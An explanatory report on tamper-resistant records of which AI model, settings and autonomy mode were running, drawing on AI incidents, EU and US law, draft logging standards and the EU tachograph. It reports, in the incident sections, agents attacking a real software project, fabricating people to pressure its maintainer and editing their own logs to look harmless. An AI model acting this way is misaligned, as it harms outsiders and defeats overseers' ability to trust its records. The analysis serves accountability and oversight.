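# Tamper-resistant records of which AI model and mode was running

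## What must a record show to prove which AI was running?

An AI log is a file that records an AI system's inputs, outputs and actions as it runs, with the time of each. A log is tamper-resistant if the people who run the system would find it hard to alter afterwards. Such logs matter when an AI system has done something consequential, such as moving money or breaking into a computer, and a court, regulator or insurer has to establish exactly what acted. The company that ran the system usually holds most of the evidence, and it may also be the one that has to pay.

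Road transport has struggled for decades to keep reliable records. Most heavy vehicles in the European Union carry a tachograph, and most interstate trucks in the United States carry an electronic logging device. Both record driving hours that some drivers and employers would rather hide, and both have a long history of falsification. AI logs are newer, and they have to record something harder to define than driving hours.

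Suppose a wholesaler pays its suppliers through an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as email and online banking. At 14:02 on a Tuesday the agent sends £40,000 to a fraudster. The company that supplied the AI is the provider; the wholesaler, which uses it, is the deployer. Each would like the fault to lie with the other, and to decide between them a court needs three facts:

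1. The model version: the one exact set of trained weights that produced the payment order. Weights are the billions of numbers that training fixes and that determine how a model responds.
2. The settings: everything besides the weights that shapes behaviour. They include the system prompt (standing instructions that come before anything a user types), the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, its tools and network access, and the safety filters around it.
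3. The autonomy mode: how much the agent could do at 14:02 without a person's approval.

The wholesaler's invoice carries a product name, which fixes none of them.

### What a product name leaves open

A provider can change a model's weights without changing its name. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and kept the name, but users found the model suddenly flattering and eager to agree. OpenAI could only guess at the cause, suggesting that several changes, each of which had looked like an improvement, may have combined to cause it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), who recount this in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want every incident report to give the exact version of the model and of the system around it.

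Two versions of a model can behave very differently. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Claude Mythos 5, from the AI company Anthropic, did so in 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The newer model more readily suspects a test, which may explain part of the gap. An investigator who had recorded only "Mythos" would not know which figure applied.

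Some services choose a model separately for each request. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT users saw one name, while a router sent easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower model that reasoned at length. Providers can also make a model cheaper to run by rounding its weights, for example from 16 bits per number to 8 or 4. The rounded copy occasionally behaves differently from the original, and providers can sell it under the same name.

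Changes to settings are even harder to notice. In May 2025 someone modified the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and without any change to its weights, Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes three changes to Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium, and it reversed this on April 7. On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour, but a bug made the clearing repeat at every turn until April 10. From April 16 to 20 a new line in the system prompt capped the length of answers, which lowered two models' results by 3% in one evaluation. None of these changes affected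 customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API).

The label "Claude Opus 4.6, April 1, 2026" fits both a Claude Code session at medium effort in which the model kept losing its earlier reasoning and an API call on the same day with neither problem.

Autonomy is the least settled of the three. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. They distinguish the autonomy that designers intended from the "effective autonomy" the agent had in the lead-up to the incident. At one end of their scale, an agent writes insecure code and a person presses "approve". At the other, a user has authorised the agent to act continuously, and the code runs before anyone has looked at it. The level can differ between tools and change partway through a task.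 The wholesaler's contract may promise that a person approves every payment above £10,000, but the court has to know whether a person approved this one. Pustozerova and colleagues want both the designed and the effective level recorded, but they leave how to document autonomy to future research.

Testing whether a model behaves as its provider describes cannot replace a record, because *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves that outputs alone cannot show which AI was running. A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Suppose the weights give "pay" a probability of 0.6 and "refuse" 0.4, and software between the model and the user multiplies these by 0.5 and 1.75. Users then get "pay" with probability 0.3 and "refuse" with 0.7. A second model, trained to give 0.3 and 0.7 with no software in between, answers in the same proportions.

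In general, let P(w) be the probability that the weights give to a word w, and Q(w) the probability that someone wants users to see. Before the model picks a word, the software adds log(Q(w)/P(w)) to that word's score. This multiplies the word's probability by Q(w)/P(w), so the result is Q(w). The method works for any Q that gives zero probability to words the model could never produce. An outsider therefore can't tell from any number of answers whether they came from this adjusted model or from one whose weights give Q directly. Testers who have a reference copy of the weights, or who can see inside the service, have more evidence.

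### Requests on the wrong servers, 2025

A provider acting in good faith can also lose track of which configuration answered which user. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse between August and early September of that year. Anthropic was serving Claude on several kinds of chip through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. From August 5, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

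Misrouting initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. On Bedrock, the misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%, and on Vertex AI fewer than 0.0004% of requests were misrouted. After one request reached a wrong server, follow-ups tended to go there too, so the errors were concentrated among particular users.

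A customer who got a bad answer during the worst hour could therefore say only that the chance the wrong server had handled the request was about one in six, or higher if the previous message had also gone wrong. To find out whether it had, the customer would have needed an entry for that request showing which server handled it.

Anthropic took weeks to find the fault. Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, and the complaints did not point to a single cause (InfoQ, 2025). On September 9, the software developer Willison (2025) quoted a notice in which Anthropic referred to "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. On September 12, the company's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed an older model, Opus 3, as also affected by the second bug. Anthropic published candid, detailed percentages on September 17, but customers had no records of their own to check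 them against.

### Filters off and internet on, 2026

The unusual settings were deliberate in the summer 2026 test described in AISI's *Incident Report*. Across 122 runs, seven models tried to find a protected piece of data on simulated computer networks. On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. In 10 of the runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

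AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking. In a number of runs the task prompt wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI says the models are not commercially available in these configurations. "Mythos 5 attacked a software developer" is therefore true of a set of weights, but it is little evidence of how the model would have behaved for a paying customer.

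The published accounts don't make clear whether Mythos 5 normally comes with the filters. AISI wrote that it had switched them off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which reports the unsanctioned behaviour in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, describes them as the safeguards that Anthropic deploys with general-release models such as Fable 5. A filter can be off because the tester switched it off or because the product never had one, and that difference would have mattered a good deal if the maintainer had sued.

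A record would also have to include the summaries an agent works from. Long tasks outgrow the text a model can take in, so the software around an agent periodically replaces the history with a summary, and the agent continues from there. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), a follow-up published in October, describes experiments in which Järviniemi and colleagues rewrote the summary as it stood just before the attack, then let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation. With 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, the model still attacked in every run. When they added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An archive that kept the system prompt but discarded the summaries would have lost the text the outcome depended on.

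### What a usable record needs

To settle the wholesaler's dispute, a record must identify the model and its settings, link both to the payment in question, and show a trustworthy time. It must also be complete and have been kept by someone with no reason to alter it.

The record must include a model identifier that changes whenever the weights change. Ezell and colleagues also ask developers to keep a change log for every new version, so that an investigator can see how earlier versions differed.

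Settings are harder to prove, because software often doesn't record them in one place. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent program OpenClaw, reports that storage may not preserve the system prompt in force or the full range of what the agent could do. An investigator then has to assume that the last configuration backup from before the incident still applied. Log entries listing the tools available in a given run can help. This evidence is good enough for finding a bug, but it is weak against a deployer who denies everything.

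The record must link the model to the action, which is easy to overlook. A certificate that the provider owns a careful, well-tested model does not show who paid the fraudster. The entry for the payment needs its own identifier, linked to the request, the session, the model and the tool call. Pustozerova and colleagues would also record whether the agent was using the employee's permissions or its own, which tools it could have used, and which it actually used.

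Recording the time accurately can be difficult because an agent's work may run on several machines at once, with clocks that disagree. On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic restored Claude Code's reasoning effort, a clock that was a few minutes off could have placed a session on the wrong side of the change. If the deployer can set the clock, anyone relying on the timestamp has to trust the deployer.

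A record is complete if nobody can omit inconvenient entries and the entries still exist when somebody asks for them. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer when it detected violations of its rules. Some laws require keeping records for more than 30 days. Ezell and colleagues also note that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. A wholesaler that discovers the fraud after six weeks may find no records left to examine. Pustozerova and colleagues call the completeness of incident reports an open research question.

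Most present records are weakest on custody. AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers on each side read the full transcripts of the July test and gave a larger group redacted copies, and AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Most deployers would offer less, but the transcripts still came from AISI's machines, and AISI's own mistakes were part of what happened. AISI volunteered those mistakes, but another operator might not. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, writes that in any such self-report "the witness is also the suspect", and compares it to a logbook that an aircraft's crew write themselves. By contrast, the manufacturer seals the flight recorder and an independent investigator opens it, so nobody has to rely on the crew's honesty.

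### Hashes, signatures and seals

A record can identify a model's weights by their hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file and that changes if the file changes at all. Under SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A file of model weights can be hundreds of gigabytes, but its SHA-256 hash is still 64 characters long, so two parties can check over the telephone whether they mean the same weights. A copy of the model with rounded weights has a different hash.

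Suppose the wholesaler's log has the line "14:02, payment £40,000, approval not required", and the wholesaler sends the hash of that line to its insurer at 14:03. If someone later deletes the word "not", the hash of the altered line will not match the insurer's copy. Someone other than the wholesaler has to hold the hash, because if it were only on the wholesaler's own disk, the person who altered the line could overwrite it with a new one.

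A digital signature ties a record to its signer. The signer has a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Only the secret key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. If the provider signs a line naming the model version, the wholesaler cannot change that line without invalidating the signature, but the provider can still write a different line and sign that. A signed statement can also be false. Sokolov points out that software can sign a well-formed record of an agent's actions after someone has swapped the underlying model, because the signature shows only which key signed, not what was running. Hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about what the machine has loaded, is an attempt to supply that missing evidence.

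A tamper-resistant record is hard to change, while a tamper-evident record shows when someone has changed it, much as a broken wax seal shows that someone has opened an envelope. The insurer's hash makes the line tamper-evident only. The wholesaler can still edit or delete the line, and the insurer can then prove that something changed, but not what the original line was unless somebody kept a copy.

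### Four ways a record fails

A record can be false when made, altered later, incomplete, or true of a different machine.

A record can be false even if nobody lied. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests. The model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anyone who filled in a log from the test plan would have entered "network access: none", which was false. Hashing and signing that entry would have protected it from later changes without making it true. To prevent this kind of error, the settings in a record need to come from the running machine instead of the plan, and something other than the operator's own software needs to read them.

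Hashes and signatures address the alteration of records. A log that an AI agent can write to is at risk from the agent as well as from the company. In AISI's incident, when a member of the public challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may do the same to its own logs.

Incomplete records are hard to detect because every entry in them may be genuine. After its own incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three cases. In August, while assembling material for METR, the company noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, reviewed 9.2 million of them in a second stage,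 and found nothing else as serious. Checking the hash of each transcript in the first batch would not have revealed the gap, because every hash would have matched. Detecting a gap requires a count kept by someone else, or numbering that makes a missing entry obvious.

A record can pass every check on the document itself and still describe the wrong machine. For example, a customer who disputed an answer from August 31, 2025 might have received an accurate, unaltered and complete printout of the standard Sonnet 4 server configuration, even though it described a server that never handled the request. In 2025 that would have been an honest mistake, but a dishonest provider could do the same thing deliberately by keeping one well-configured server for auditors and answering customers from a cheaper one. Even an accurate record of the right machine from last week is inadequate if someone has changed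 the model since. The only safeguard is to link the record to the particular action, with a time that the operator cannot set.

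## What records must AI companies keep by law?

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that requires AI systems to keep logs. Its logging rules start in December 2027 at the earliest, cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk, and let the provider decide almost everything the log contains. California and New York require developers to report very serious incidents, but their incident rules do not require a log of what a system did.

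### Which systems, and from when

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring credit, marking exams and some police work. Annex I lists product laws, so an AI component that keeps a medical device or a lift safe can also be high-risk. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices is on neither list, so the wholesaler and its provider have no logging duties under the Act. The rules would apply if a provider sold the same agent, with the same weights, for shortlisting job applicants.

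The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on logs, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. On July 8, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for products under Annex I. The lawmakers said that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. They also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, and the Commission must add equivalent rules, including those on logs and incident reports, to the machinery law by August 2028. Other parts of the Act kept their date, and enforcement began on August 2, 2026, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported.

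Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. If public authorities are the intended users, providers and deployers must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change.

This exemption suits lifts better than language models, whose weights can be replaced after release. Under the Act, a change is significant if the provider did not plan for it in its original assessment and it affects either the system's compliance or its intended purpose. A provider that had planned for regular retraining could argue that it may replace the weights many times and stay exempt. An authority that disagreed would want a history of the versions, but the Act's logging rules don't require an exempt provider to keep one.

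### What has to be in the log

Article 12 requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The log must capture events that help people notice when the system has become risky or changed substantially, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. The provider works out which events those are.

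Only remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, has a minimum list of fields to log. The log must include when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The last field comes closest to a record of autonomy, since it shows which people were involved before anyone relied on the match. The list omits the model version, so a police force could log every required field for a false match and still not know which version of the software made it.

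Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires the provider's technical documentation to state the system's version and how it relates to earlier ones, and Article 18 requires the provider to keep that documentation for ten years. This helps an investigator who already knows which version was running. It would not have helped a Claude customer whose request went to the wrong server in August 2025, because the documentation describes the product, not individual requests.

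Article 19, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024), requires providers to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" and at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, according to *record keeping*, a guide to these articles. Each company has to keep only the logs under its own control. In a dispute like the wholesaler's, the provider would typically hold the evidence of which weights ran and the deployer the evidence of who approved the payment. Neither article requires an identifier linking the two sets of logs.

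Neither article requires hashes, signatures or a copy outside the company. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist interference by unauthorised outsiders, which does not cover a company editing its own log.

### How authorities get the logs

Article 21 requires a provider to give an authority access to its logs in response to a reasoned request. Article 74 also gives authorities access to documentation and training data, and to source code if other ways of checking the system have failed.

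The 2026 amendments gave further powers to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI. These powers apply mainly to systems where the same company or corporate group made both the general-purpose model and the product built on it. The Office's officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, seal rooms and question staff. They can also bring in outside experts and order a company to retain any data they consider necessary. A company that resists risks penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, and a company that supplies misleading information risks a separate fine.

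These powers are strong against a company that still has its records, but a retention order cannot recover a deleted log. EU law gives the AI Office five years from an infringement to act, while the minimum retention period for logs is six months. If a hiring system wrongly rejected someone in January 2028, the company could in many cases lawfully delete the log that August, although the Office could act until January 2033.

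A fine for misleading information also deters companies only if somebody can tell that the information is misleading. The officials would copy a log that the company wrote and stored, and the logging articles give them no independent copy to compare it with. The rejected applicant can complain to an authority but has no right under these provisions to inspect the log.

### Reports after an incident

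| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
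| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | January 2027 |

The amendments did not postpone Article 73, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It will therefore have little effect before then. A serious incident means a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A deployer that notices one must tell the provider first and then the authorities. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duties.

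Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of an incident's cause. Without this rule, a provider might well replace the model within an hour of a serious incident, for good safety reasons, and destroy the best evidence. The rule keeps the provider's own investigation from compromising the system, but it applies only once there is an incident to investigate. If the provider had already replaced the weights in a routine update the week before, the old weights may no longer exist.

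California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event count:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage
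- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The report has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. It does not have to name the exact weights, the settings or the permissions the model had.

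The threshold is so high that most of the incidents in the previous section would probably fall below it. A £40,000 fraud is far too small to meet it. In AISI's July test, nobody was hurt, and Mythos 5 tried to deceive a stranger, not its developer. AISI and Anthropic published what they knew about the test anyway.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline but requires little more. The legislature's original text required the date, the reasons the event qualified and a short plain statement, much as California's law does. Under the version Hochul and legislators agreed on, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

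Both state laws apply to the company that trained a large model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined similar thresholds in the EU, the UK and a US executive order that is no longer in force, and found that none imposed obligations at inference, the stage when a trained model answers requests. A developer can make a smaller model far more capable at that stage by letting it reason for longer or giving it tools, but a threshold based on training does not account for these settings.

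No general federal law requires companies to report AI incidents, although some sectors have their own rules, such as crash reports for automated cars. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) surveys the federal documents on identifying AI agents and finds no federal law on AI identity. It lists a concept paper from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that names five areas to work on but gives no implementation guidance, a standards initiative for agents that began in February 2026, and a White House budget office memorandum that governs federal agencies' own use of AI. If a US company's agent empties a customer's account, the company may have to answer to a court or a banking regulator, but no federal AI law specifies in advance what it must record.

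### What the draft standards add

Article 12 is so general that technical standards will largely determine what companies log. If the European Commission finds that a European standard accurately reflects the Act, it lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard is then presumed to comply, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

The international ISO/IEC 24970 and its European companion, prEN 18229-1, are draft standards for logging. The European draft refers to the international one and ties it to the Act. By June 5, 2026, the international draft had reached its final stage and the European one had just gone out for comment, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). The catalogue entry for the European draft gives May 30, 2027 as its publication date, six months before the first logging duties begin. The first standard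 that the Commission listed under the Act, in October 2026, covers quality management (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026).

To speed up their work, CEN and CENELEC (2025), which write European standards, decided in October 2025 that AI drafts could skip the final vote if the comment round went well. Comments from that round are then held for the next version. So if someone objected that the logging draft failed to identify the model's weights, the first edition could appear without a fix. Outsiders also find the work hard to follow. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on November 27.

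The European draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, goes further than the Act on model versions. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to check that the system matched "the version placed on the market" and stayed within its intended purpose. It doesn't specify whether "version" means a product release or one exact set of weights. If it means a release, a provider could pass the check with the kind of label that failed to separate the two Claude configurations of April 1, 2026. The draft also bases how long logs must be kept on the type of harm. If the harm is irreversible, the company must keep them until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For a medical system whose mistakes take years to show, that could mean far longer than six months.

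The international draft describes an individual entry in more detail. In CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, an entry can include:

- the time
- a source identifier, meaning the component, system or user that generated the entry
- a code for the type of event, such as an error or a user override
- the data itself, such as inputs and outputs
- a severity level

The word "can" here marks only a possibility, since standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Even timestamps are only a recommendation in this draft, although a company that uses them must explain and justify their accuracy.

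VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association, summarises the fields in the draft's chapter on what to log. Most describe errors: the error code, message and severity, the operation that failed, and any retries, fallbacks and recovery steps. The rest are times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The list is sensible for finding out why software crashed, but most of its fields would be empty for the wholesaler's agent, which sent the money without any technical error.

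A component identifier could be the hash of the model's weights, but VDE's summary does not mention hashes. User identifiers may not help much either. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave AI agents their own identities, while 45.6% used shared access keys for them. If five agents share a key, logging the key does not show which of them paid a fraudster.

The draft is more promising on autonomy. It defines a "transfer of control" between a person and a system, and it suggests logging decisions, such as approving a transaction, whether the system takes them alone or with a person involved. A company could build a good record of the autonomy mode from these definitions, but VDE's list has no separate field for whether a person approved the action.

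Under the draft, the organisation must identify what its logs need to stay intact and confidential, and logging can include checks for tampering. A governance scheme determines who may read, write or delete entries. Outsiders get access only if they have permission and can store the logs securely. These terms leave the logs in the company's custody, and a company could meet them with a log that its own administrators can rewrite.

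### The case for lighter duties

Privacy is the most serious objection to stricter rules. People tell AI systems about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a log of inputs and outputs keeps a record that a thief or opposing lawyer could obtain. Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. VDE reads the international draft as allowing long-term storage only for logs that a law or regulation requires.

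Companies also have secrets to protect. A competitor could copy a carefully written system prompt, and an attacker who knew exactly how a safety filter worked could evade it more easily. The introduction to the international draft warns that logging adds complexity and cost and can slow a system down. It adds that developers often learn which events matter only after a system is in use, which is an argument against fixing a long list of fields in law. In explaining the 2026 amendments, EU lawmakers similarly said that companies faced a heavier burden than expected because standards were unfinished.

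These objections are much weaker against a short record of the model version, the settings and the approval. A hash of a model's weights contains no information about users. Otsuka and colleagues list hashes of weights and of system prompts among the usual ways to identify a model and an agent, and a hash of a long system prompt does not reveal its wording. If each entry took 500 bytes, an agent service that performed a million actions a day would fill about 90 gigabytes in six months, which fits on a laptop. Developers can also know before deployment that these facts will matter, because almost any dispute about an AI system's actions will depend on them.

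Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI systems in use and found that 15 rely on technology that major providers already run commercially. However, they work only if the company running the system cooperates, and a log meant for court has to allow for a company that does not.

In some cases, the short record would still not be enough. An agent's actions can depend on the wording of its working summary, as in AISI's replays, and no one can recover that wording from a hash. Someone has to keep the text, despite the cost and the risk to privacy. SB 53 offers a compromise for the safety documents that developers must publish. Developers may black out trade secrets, but they must describe and justify what they removed, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. A similar rule for logs would protect secrets and preserve the text, but the company under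 investigation would hold the only complete copy.

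## How does the EU tachograph protect a driver's record?

A tachograph is a device in the cab of a truck or bus that records driving time, rest, speed and distance. Drivers in the European Union may normally drive for nine hours a day and must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving. A haulier can earn more money by breaking these limits. According to the European Commission's *Tachograph* page, the EU requires tachographs in new goods vehicles above 3.5 tonnes and in new vehicles that carry more than nine people, including the driver.

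The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) divides the duties for the tachograph among manufacturers, authorities, workshops, hauliers and drivers, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) sets the technical requirements. Under these laws, the haulier owns the device and keeps copies of its data, but others approve the design, certify the keys, calibrate the device and inspect it.

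### From paper charts to satellite signals

| Generation | In new vehicles from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Analogue | 1986 | A stylus marks speed, distance and activity on a paper chart |
| Digital | May 1, 2006 | Chip cards and digitally signed data |
| Smart, version 1 | June 15, 2019 | Satellite positions and a radio message for roadside officers |
| Smart, version 2 | August 21, 2023 | Authenticated satellite signals and automatic border records |

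These dates come from the *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014*, which the enforcement body CORTE, the trade-union body ETF, the haulage body IRU and the consultancy SQUARIS Consultants prepared for the Commission. With an analogue tachograph, the driver writes a name, places and odometer readings on the chart by hand, and an officer must judge by eye whether the marks are genuine.

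Trucks that work outside their country of registration had to replace analogue and first-generation digital tachographs by the end of 2024, and version 1 smart tachographs by August 18, 2025. Trucks that work only in their country of registration may keep the older devices, so an officer can still encounter a 2006 design. On July 1, 2026, the requirement extended to vans of 2.5 to 3.5 tonnes that carry goods for hire across borders or do domestic jobs in a foreign country (cabotage). Purely domestic vans are exempt, according to the European Labour Authority's *Driving and rest rules and compulsory tachographs apply to light commercial vehicles*.

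### A journey from Poznań to Rotterdam

Suppose someone drives a truck with a version 2 tachograph from Poznań in Poland to Rotterdam. The trip is about 950 kilometres, or twelve hours at 80 km/h, so one driver cannot lawfully finish it in a day.

The record begins at the gearbox, where a motion sensor sends out electrical pulses as the truck moves. The vehicle unit in the cab counts them. It is a box with a processor, clock, memory, printer and two card slots. If the truck produces 8,000 pulses per kilometre and the unit counts 160,000 in 15 minutes, the truck has covered 20 kilometres at an average of 80 km/h. These figures are right only if the unit has the correct number of pulses per kilometre, which depends on the gearbox and the tyres, so the calibration needs as much protection as the data.

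A numbered seal protects the point where the sensor joins the gearbox. The sensor and the unit are also paired so that they can authenticate each other cryptographically. If the data stop or fail an integrity check, the unit records a "motion data error".

Before setting off, the driver inserts a personal card with a chip. A driver may hold only one valid card, and the national authority checks other countries' registers electronically before issuing it. The unit locks the card in the slot and releases it only when the truck is stationary and the data have been saved to the card. If someone drives without a card, the unit records that.

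The tachograph unit stores the driver's activities in its own memory and on the driver's card, so the haulier's truck keeps one copy and the driver carries another. The card holds at least 56 days of activity. To delete a drive, someone would have to alter both copies consistently, along with the odometer and the record of which cards were in the slots. The card cannot prove who is driving, and only an officer who stops the truck can compare the driver with the name on the card.

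While the truck is moving, the unit automatically records "driving", and the driver cannot change this. When the truck stops, the unit switches to "work", which the driver may change to "rest" or "availability" (waiting for a job). If the driver spends an hour unloading furniture and selects "rest", the record is false even though the seals are intact and the signatures valid. Records of work done away from the truck can be false in the same way, because the driver enters them by hand when inserting the card.

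When the haulier downloads the data, the unit digitally signs the copy, so nobody in the office can change nine hours and forty minutes to nine hours unnoticed. Downloading does not delete anything from the unit, and the haulier must give the files to any authorised officer who asks.

### The satellite as a second witness

If a record depends on one sensor, anyone who controls that sensor can falsify the record. Since 2019, the vehicle unit has therefore compared the sensor's data with movement calculated from satellite positions. If the satellite positions show the truck moving at 80 km/h while the sensor data show it parked, the unit records a "vehicle motion conflict". Version 2 can also use a movement sensor inside the unit, according to *Smart Tachograph 2* by Logistics UK, a British haulage association. The unit records a separate event if it loses the satellite signal for more than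 three hours of driving.

The comparison runs all the time, but the unit permanently stores a position at only a few points:

- the start and end of each working day
- every three hours of accumulated driving
- each border crossing
- each loading or unloading

The whole trip to Rotterdam would leave about a dozen positions in the record. The unit hides all other positions from every user and deletes them once it no longer needs them for the comparison. This is a good answer to part of the privacy objection to AI logs, because a device can check a lot of data and keep very little.

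An ordinary satellite navigation receiver cannot distinguish fake signals from real ones. Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, now protects its messages with a service called OSNMA (Open Service Navigation Message Authentication). A satellite sends a code computed from its message and a secret key, then releases the key a little later so that the receiver can check the code. A forger would need the key before its release to compute a valid code. The receiver stores no secret key, so nobody can steal one from it.

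The EU's space programme agency, EUSPA, writes in *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide* that OSNMA does not prevent spoofing (sending false signals) or jamming (drowning out real ones), although it makes spoofing significantly harder.

Engineers had been working on OSNMA since at least 2013, according to the European Commission's *How Galileo OSNMA helps counter GNSS spoofing* (2025). EUSPA's *From Testing to Operations* dates the service's official start to July 24, 2025, almost two years after version 2 tachographs became compulsory. In the meantime, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/980* (2023) allowed "transitional" units, which treat every valid position as authenticated without checking it. They store the position with a flag set to "authenticated", and a symbol on the printout shows that the unit assumed the position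 was authentic.

A software update can make these units do the real check, but the 2023 regulation set no deadline for installing it. Manufacturers could put transitional units into new vehicles until five months after the service began. The final version has been compulsory in new vehicles since December 24, 2025, according to Eurowag's *Tachograph Forum organized by European Commission, DG MOVE* (2026). An officer who reads "authenticated" in a record from 2026 therefore needs to know the unit's software version to tell whether any check took place. Manufacturers must report the transitional versions to the Commission, which publishes a list of them. Like the AI product names described earlier, "authenticated" can refer to two different mechanisms, but the officer can use this list to distinguish them.

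The tachograph also checks its clock against satellite time. In the first smart tachographs, a difference of more than a minute triggered a "time conflict", according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/502* (2018). The transitional version 2 units allow a difference of three seconds plus the clock's permitted daily drift. A driver can change the displayed time zone, but only a workshop can adjust the underlying time by hand.

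The unit does not have room for every time conflict. It keeps the most serious one from each of the last ten days on which one occurred, and the five most serious from the past year. Each record includes a count of similar events that day, which can show that others occurred even when their details are gone.

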